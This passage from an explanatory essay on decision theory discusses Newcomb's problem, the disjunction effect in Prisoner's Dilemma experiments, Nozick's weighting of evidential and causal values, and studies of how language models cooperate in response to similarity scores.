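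Another of their tests did involve learning. One arm of a gambling machine paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other paid 1 with probability 0.3, but the agent didn't know which was which. In a risky world, the arm that paid more often also sometimes cost the agent 1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent left that probability unspecified. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy for someone who knows what the world is like.

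| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Its initial probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | Unspecified | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | Unspecified | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the act with the highest expected value. Thompson sampling, which chooses acts partly at random to learn more, barely helped the agent with the wrong initial probability. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided that agent's large losses without having to guess the right probability, but its caution substantially reduced its payoff when the world was probably safe.

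### Choices that happen only once

Repeated trials give an agent reasons to take one box that may not apply to a single choice. If a predictor expects the agent to repeat its previous act, and the prizes are 5 and 10, taking one box gives up 5 now to gain 10 in the next round. This is worthwhile if the agent values a reward in the next round more than half as much as the same reward now. Demski raised the case of an agent that cares too little about the future for this to be worthwhile, and Kosoy accepted that it should take both boxes. Demski replied that the same agent would want to bind itself to take one box next time, which suggested to him that its way of choosing was at fault.

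Demski then considered an agent facing its last Newcomb problem. Its choice can't affect any later rounds, so it takes both boxes, and even a fairly weak predictor can foresee this and leave the opaque box empty. If the predictor will do this whatever happens in the round before, the agent has no reason to take one box in that round either. The same argument can extend back through many rounds, and an agent that predictably took one box would have earned more in all of them.

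Kosoy again asked how the agent could know that the predictor would be right. The agent might have met many other predictors, but then it would have learned from them that taking one box brings the money. She also doubted that every problem with a weak predictor was a fair test. In the extreme case, the predictor could be a program that always defects, with a comment in its code that it does so only because it knows the other player will defect.

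Demski suggested that an agent could imagine smaller, similar problems and practise on them before making its only real choice. It might learn to decide early, while its reasoning was still simple enough for the predictor to follow. Kosoy found this "sort of reasonable" and described how an agent could learn to avoid calculations that require too much computation for the predictor to simulate, though her version still used repeated rounds. For a single choice, someone would have to specify which imagined problems count as similar, much as a follower of EDT has to choose a reference class.

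Nozick's chooser can learn from experience, since the being has correctly predicted her earlier choices and those of other people. But if each person on record had firmly settled on one act, a matching predictor and a sampling predictor would have produced the same record. The predictors differ only when someone gives both acts some chance, and Nozick's coin-flip clause prevents such cases from showing which kind the being is. The chooser can therefore learn that committed one-boxers find the money, but not what would happen to one who took both boxes at the last moment.

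## How people and language models answer without a stated procedure

Most people who answer Newcomb's problem or the Prisoner's Dilemma have only a short description and their own judgement, without the record of earlier predictions that Nozick's chooser can study. They state no procedure, but they may still follow one, just as people follow rules of grammar they couldn't write down. Psychologists can test this by changing one detail of a problem and checking whether the answers change as a particular rule implies.

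### Knowing the other player's move

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through Uncertainty*, compared three versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which participants knew that the other player had defected, knew that the other player had cooperated, or didn't know the other player's move. According to *Prisoner's Dilemma, Cooperation and Personality*, the same people played all three versions. They defected 97% of the time against a known defector and 84% of the time against a known cooperator, but only 63% of the time when they didn't know.

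If participants who didn't know the other player's move had given defection a probability of p, and had chosen as they would have after learning the move, their defection rate would have been 0.97p + 0.84(1 − p), which is at least 84% for any p. The result also conflicts with Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*, under which someone who would choose an option after learning that a condition holds, and also after learning that it doesn't, should choose it without knowing whether the condition holds.

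Participants cooperated 37% of the time when they didn't know the other player's move, compared with 16% and 3% in the two versions where they did. Even if everyone who cooperated in either of those versions also cooperated when the move was unknown, they would account for at most 19 of the 37 percentage points. So in at least 18% of cases, the same person would have defected against both known moves but cooperated against an unknown one. The table shows what several rules recommend with the usual payoffs.

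| Rule | Other player defected | Other player cooperated | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| EDT, if the players are probably alike | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| EDT, if the choices are unconnected | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Cooperate only with those who cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Depends on the expected move |
| CDT, with the other's payoff counting more than half as much as one's own | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |

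Of these rules, only EDT with a belief in similarity recommends defecting in both cases where a participant knows the other player's move and cooperating when she doesn't. Once she knows the move, her own choice is no longer evidence about it, so EDT recommends defecting. FDT gives the same three answers against an exact copy who has been told nothing, because an informed player and the copy decide from different inputs.

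Shafir and Tversky thought that people facing an unknown outcome often fail to work through each possibility, and so miss an option that they would choose in every case. They gave the same explanation for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, and did not conclude that their participants were following EDT.

EDT explains the cooperation only if participants were confident that they and the other player would choose alike. In *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 72 students play 150 rounds each against fictitious opponents presented as random and anonymous. The payoffs varied from round to round. With the average payoffs, a follower of EDT would cooperate only if she thought a match at least 80% likely. When the students didn't know the other player's move, they defected 64% of the time, so two choices drawn at random from different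 students would have matched only about 54% of the time. Some students may have overestimated the chance of a match, but the researchers did not ask them.

*Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making* (Moreira and Wichert, 2016) collects results from Shafir and Tversky and from four later studies (Croson; Li and Taplin; Busemeyer and colleagues; Hristova and Grinberg). The table gives the defection rates from these five studies and from the 2026 experiment.

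| | Other player defected | Other player cooperated | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 97% | 84% | 63% |
| Croson | 67% | 32% | 30% |
| Li and Taplin | 82% | 77% | 72% |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 91% | 84% | 66% |
| Hristova and Grinberg | 97% | 93% | 88% |
| Xin and colleagues | 80% | 70% | 64% |

The defection rate is always lowest when the other player's move is unknown, but the gap between it and the next lowest rate ranges from 2 to 21 points. An average can also include experiments that don't fit the pattern. *Brainwave Phase Stability* lists seven experiments whose averages match the figures for Li and Taplin. In four of them, people defected least often when they didn't know the other player's move. In one, the rate for an unknown move equalled the lower of the two rates for known moves, and in the other two it fell between them.

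A gamble with no second player can test Shafir and Tversky's explanation. Each round offered an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. Of the people who knew they had won the previous round, 69% played again, as did 58% of those who knew they had lost, but only 37% of those who didn't know the result. Nobody's choice here is evidence about a similar player, so EDT can't explain the drop the way it explains cooperation. But the finding is less secure than the one for the Prisoner's Dilemma. FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records a 2021 study that did not reproduce it.

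Xin and colleagues looked for a cause by analysing how long people took to choose. Their model treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence towards one option, and separates a person's initial leaning from the strength of the evidence that builds up during deliberation. The evidence towards defection was weaker when people didn't know the other player's move. Learning that the other player had defected also shifted the initial leaning towards defection, but learning that the other player had cooperated did not change it. Changes in the strength of the evidence accounted for 60–65% of the explained variation, and changes in the initial leaning for about a third.

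These results describe a process that produces choices with some probability, not a decision theory. A weaker push towards defection could come from thinking less about each possible move or from thinking about how the other player's choice might resemble one's own, and response times don't show which.

### What people do with Newcomb's boxes

In *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, Greene, Latham and colleagues (2024) reviewed earlier polls on Newcomb's problem and ran two experiments.

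| Who answered | Number | Took one box |
|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American* readers, 1974 | 652 | 74% |
| MacCrimmon and Larson's participants, 1979 | 19 | 89% |
| Shafir and Tversky's participants, 1992 | 40 | 65% |
| Greene and colleagues, first experiment | 99 | 85% |
| Greene and colleagues, second experiment | 92 | 34% |

The magazine's readers volunteered their answers after reading an argument for each side. Academic philosophers lean slightly the other way. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 31% accepted or leaned towards one-boxing and about 40% towards two-boxing. The rest were undecided, didn't know the problem or held some other view.

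The two recent experiments produced very different results after small changes to the scenario. In both, a game-show host offers a contestant 1,000 dollars. If a machine predicted that the contestant would refuse, it has already put a million dollars in the contestant's bank account. The machine has made two million predictions without a mistake. Refusing the thousand therefore corresponds to one-boxing. The second version added that the machine bases its predictions on information it collects about contestants before the show. Greene and colleagues suggest that this addition made people less likely to imagine their choice influencing the prediction backward in time.

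That explanation is plausible, and it agrees with Neal's hope that people would take both boxes once they pictured a realistic predictor. But the second experiment also recruited people from a different website and asked four comprehension questions instead of two, so the 51-point difference cannot be attributed entirely to any one change. In both experiments, more than 70% of the people recruited failed the checks or the comprehension questions, so the percentages come from a small and unusually careful group.

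Greene and colleagues also tested whether two-boxers reason as causal theorists do. A follower of CDT who trusts the machine takes the thousand, but she would be glad to learn that she had refused it, because she would then almost certainly be rich. Participants imagined waking up the next morning unable to remember their choice, and said which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. The last column of the table below gives the beliefs under which each pair of answers fits one of the theories.

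| Choice | Preferred news | First experiment | Second experiment | What would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refused | 76 | 30 | EDT with trust in the machine, or CDT with a belief that the choice affects the prediction |
| Refuse | Took it | 8 | 1 | Neither theory |
| Take it | Refused | 6 | 5 | CDT with trust in the machine |
| Take it | Took it | 9 | 56 | Either theory, with a belief that the machine can't predict this choice |

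In the second experiment, only 5 of the 61 people who took the thousand gave both answers that CDT recommends to someone who trusts the machine. The other 56 made the choice CDT recommends without drawing its usual distinction between a good choice and good news. They may have doubted that the machine could predict them, despite its record. They may also have wanted to learn that they had done what they thought sensible, whatever that implied about their winnings.

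Two-boxers were about as likely as one-boxers to prefer a pain in the past to one in the future, even if the past pain was worse. In the first experiment, 40% of two-boxers and 36% of one-boxers had this preference, and in the second, 38% of two-boxers and 42% of one-boxers did. The preference is common, and the comparison tested whether two-boxers care less about the past in general, since people who argue for two-boxing also disregard what has already happened.

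Who or what makes the prediction may also matter. In *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards*, Naito and Shirado (2026) gave 1,305 participants a version of Newcomb's Problem with an AI predictor and found that over 40% treated the AI as an authority on what they would do. Naito and Shirado argue that this belief can lead people to restrict their own choices and give up a guaranteed reward.

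People disagree so much that it is risky to test a theory against "the" intuitive answer. The LessWrong post *How to not do decision theory backwards* argues that intuitions about verdicts should not directly justify a decision theory, even when theorists weigh them against general principles. A defender of case-by-case judgement can reply that some changes of mind are reasonable responses to relevant facts. For example, someone might refuse the thousand because she suspects backwards causation, then take it once the story rules that out.

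### Changing the sum in the visible box

Nozick took both boxes, but Schmidtz and Wright recount that he later wrote in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) that it is "unreasonable to place absolute confidence" in any single principle for such cases. Few people are comfortable with both of the extreme choices that such confidence can require. Someone fully confident in the dominance argument would take both boxes even if the visible one held a single dollar, and someone fully confident in EDT's calculation would take only the opaque box even if the visible one held nearly a million, provided that the predictor was accurate enough.

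His proposal was to give some weight to each kind of value. With weights that add up to 1,

Decision value of A = w × (EDT value of A) + (1 − w) × (CDT value of A)

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time about both choices, and the visible box holds v dollars. By CDT's calculation, taking one box is worse by v. By EDT's, it is better by 900,000 − 100,000 − v = 800,000 − v. The weighted advantage of taking one box is therefore

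w(800,000 − v) − (1 − w)v = 800,000w − v

A person who gives EDT a weight of 0.1 would switch to two-boxing when v passed 80,000 dollars.

| Visible box | CDT's advantage for one box | EDT's advantage for one box | Weighted advantage, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | −$1 | $799,999 | $79,999 |
| $1,000 | −$1,000 | $799,000 | $79,000 |
| $80,000 | −$80,000 | $720,000 | $0 |
| $500,000 | −$500,000 | $300,000 | −$420,000 |

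With the usual 1,000 dollars, any weight above 0.00125 is enough for one-boxing. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* similarly argues that even someone who thinks CDT is probably right might take one box, because much more money is at stake if a one-boxing theory is correct.

If we work out the weight w from a person's switching point in one problem, the formula only records what she already thinks. It becomes a rule when she has to use the same w in other problems. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, cooperating with an exact copy is better by 20 according to EDT and worse by 20 according to CDT, so she should cooperate only if w is above 0.5. The person who switches at 80,000 dollars should therefore defect against her own copy. If she insists on cooperating, she is either using a different weight for each problem or not weighing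 the two values in this way.

The weight is also hard to measure. If the predictor's accuracy is R, the switching point is

v = 1,000,000 × w × (2R − 1)

A switching point of 80,000 dollars fits w = 0.1 and R = 0.9. It also fits w = 1 and R = 0.54, which describes someone who follows only EDT and thinks the predictor is barely better than chance. An experimenter who asks only what people would do can't tell these two cases apart. She would also have to find out how accurate they think the predictor is and how much each extra dollar matters to them.

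People's judgements also depend on details that the expected utility formula leaves out. Schmidtz and Wright expect that nobody would refuse a thousand dollars while walking out of the door with the opaque box, although CDT and EDT would give the same answers there as on the stage. Nozick found one-boxing compelling if the predictor was known never to be wrong. Schmidtz and Wright reply with a predictor who has no million to put in the box. The woman who hands over the opaque box tells every player this, so they all take the thousand as well, and the predictor is never wrong. Schmidtz and Wright conclude that calculating expected utility is a heuristic, and that people have to judge whether it suits a case before they use it.

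### Language models and a similarity score

Experiments on language models avoid some of these difficulties. A researcher can ask a model the same question many times without including its earlier answers in the prompt, and can change a single number between trials.

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors published a set of questions on Newcomb-like problems. Some test skill and have an answer that all decision theorists accept, such as what EDT recommends in a fully described case. Others ask about attitudes on which decision theorists disagree, such as whether one *should* take one box. The skill questions help to interpret the attitude answers, because a model that can't work out what EDT recommends isn't reaching EDT's verdicts by calculating them. More skilled models tended to favour EDT more, and Anthropic reported the same association in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. The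 association doesn't show that EDT is right, since skill and attitude could both come from the same training texts.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether models cooperate more when they believe the other player resembles them. They had nine models play a single Prisoner's Dilemma and gave each a similarity score for the two players, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. At this stage, the scores weren't based on any measurement. They collected ten answers for every setting. In two further settings, they either left similarity out of the prompt or told the model that the score was unavailable.

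| Model | No mention of similarity | As the score rises |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Defects | Changes abruptly to full cooperation, at a score between 60% and 80% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Defects | Changes to full cooperation over several steps |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Defects | Rises from full defection to full cooperation |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects | Still defects at 100% |
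| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Defects | Cooperates in 70% of answers at a score of 80%, and in none at higher scores |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both moves | Cooperates slightly more often |

GPT-5.4 mini's answers fit CDT, and its written reasoning often treated the other player as a separate decision-maker whose move it couldn't control. The six models that switched to full cooperation behaved roughly as EDT recommends. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers fit neither theory, at least if a higher score always means a better chance of a match. With only ten answers, a rate of 70% is uncertain by about 14 points either way, which is too little to explain a fall to zero.

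To apply EDT, a model has to convert the similarity score into a probability. Many models took a score of X as the chance that the other player would make the same move. For the remaining probability, they most often assumed that the other player would defect, as standard game theory recommends, but in a few answers they assumed that it would do the opposite of their own move. With the payoffs used here, these assumptions lead to different thresholds.

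| If the players don't match, the other player | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Cooperate if X is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects anyway | 10 + 40X | 30 | 50% |
| Does the opposite | 10 + 40X | 70 − 40X | 75% |

At a score of 60%, two models could both follow EDT, read the same prompt and still choose differently.

Kundu and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into an equilibrium concept. All players start with the same strategy, and if one switches, each of the others also switches with probability b. The strategy is stable if no player would gain by switching. When b is 0, this is the ordinary test for a Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, the only stable strategies are those that are best if everyone uses them, as in Hofstadter's superrationality. With the usual payoffs, switching from defection to cooperation changes a player's expected payoff by 40b − 20, so mutual defection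 is stable when b is below 0.5 and mutual cooperation is stable when b is above 0.5.

When Kundu and colleagues changed the payoffs, the models' cooperation changed largely as this theory predicts, and the match was closer when the models reasoned for longer. Correctly predicting answers to new payoffs is better evidence for a rule than fitting answers already collected.

### Changing the words

Other changes to the prompt should not have affected a model that followed a fixed rule. Some models cooperated much less often when the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar. A follower of EDT should treat a similarity of 80% and a difference of 20% alike if they mean the same thing. But a model might reasonably think they mean different things, because it isn't clear from either word exactly what was measured.

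Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated in some answers when the prompt mentioned a score but said it was unavailable. A player could take the mention of a score as a hint that somebody considered the players comparable, though it is weak evidence that they match.

In later tests, Kundu and colleagues based the scores on how the models answered existing sets of questions, including moral dilemmas, science problems and personality tests. The choice of questions had little or no effect on cooperation. Gemini and Claude responded even to random scores, which carry no information about how the other player will choose. When the models instead read each other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they consistently rated the other player as very similar and cooperated more reliably. Those ratings may not have been accurate, and the quality of EDT's advice depends on the accuracy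 of the probabilities it uses.

In related work that Kundu and colleagues cite, researchers told models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. The models' cooperation depended on whether they expected the other player to reason as they did, not on whether both players were the same model. EDT would recommend this, since two copies of one model may receive different information and choose differently.

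### What consistent answers can show

Someone who follows a single rule can one-box in Newcomb's problem and still defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. EDT recommends one-boxing when the chance of a match is above 50.05% but cooperating only when it is above 75%. A person who follows EDT and thinks that both the predictor and her twin have a 60% chance of matching her should therefore take one box and defect. Judging whether her answers are consistent requires knowing her probabilities.

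Answers that match a decision theory's recommendations are weak evidence that the player follows that theory. EDT and FDT both recommend one-boxing when the predictor has an accurate model of the player, and cooperating with an exact copy. A player who does both could be following either theory, or could have memorised the two answers in a philosophy course. Similarly, a language model's abrupt change to cooperation could come from a list that assigns a move to each of eleven scores, without any comparison of payoffs.

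The reasons that people or models give can narrow the possible explanations for their choices. Kundu and colleagues used another language model to check the written reasoning for seventeen predefined kinds of justification. Getting the best result for oneself was an important consideration for every model, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers. These results make simple generosity an unlikely explanation of the cooperation, but they don't prove that the written arguments produced the choices, because a model, like a person, can justify an answer that it reached in some other way.

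Cases where the remaining candidate theories disagree would distinguish between them better. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the million is visible, EDT recommends taking both boxes, while FDT recommends taking only the one with the million. An experimenter could present this case to the six models that cooperated fully at a score of 100%, after checking that each understood how the predictor works.
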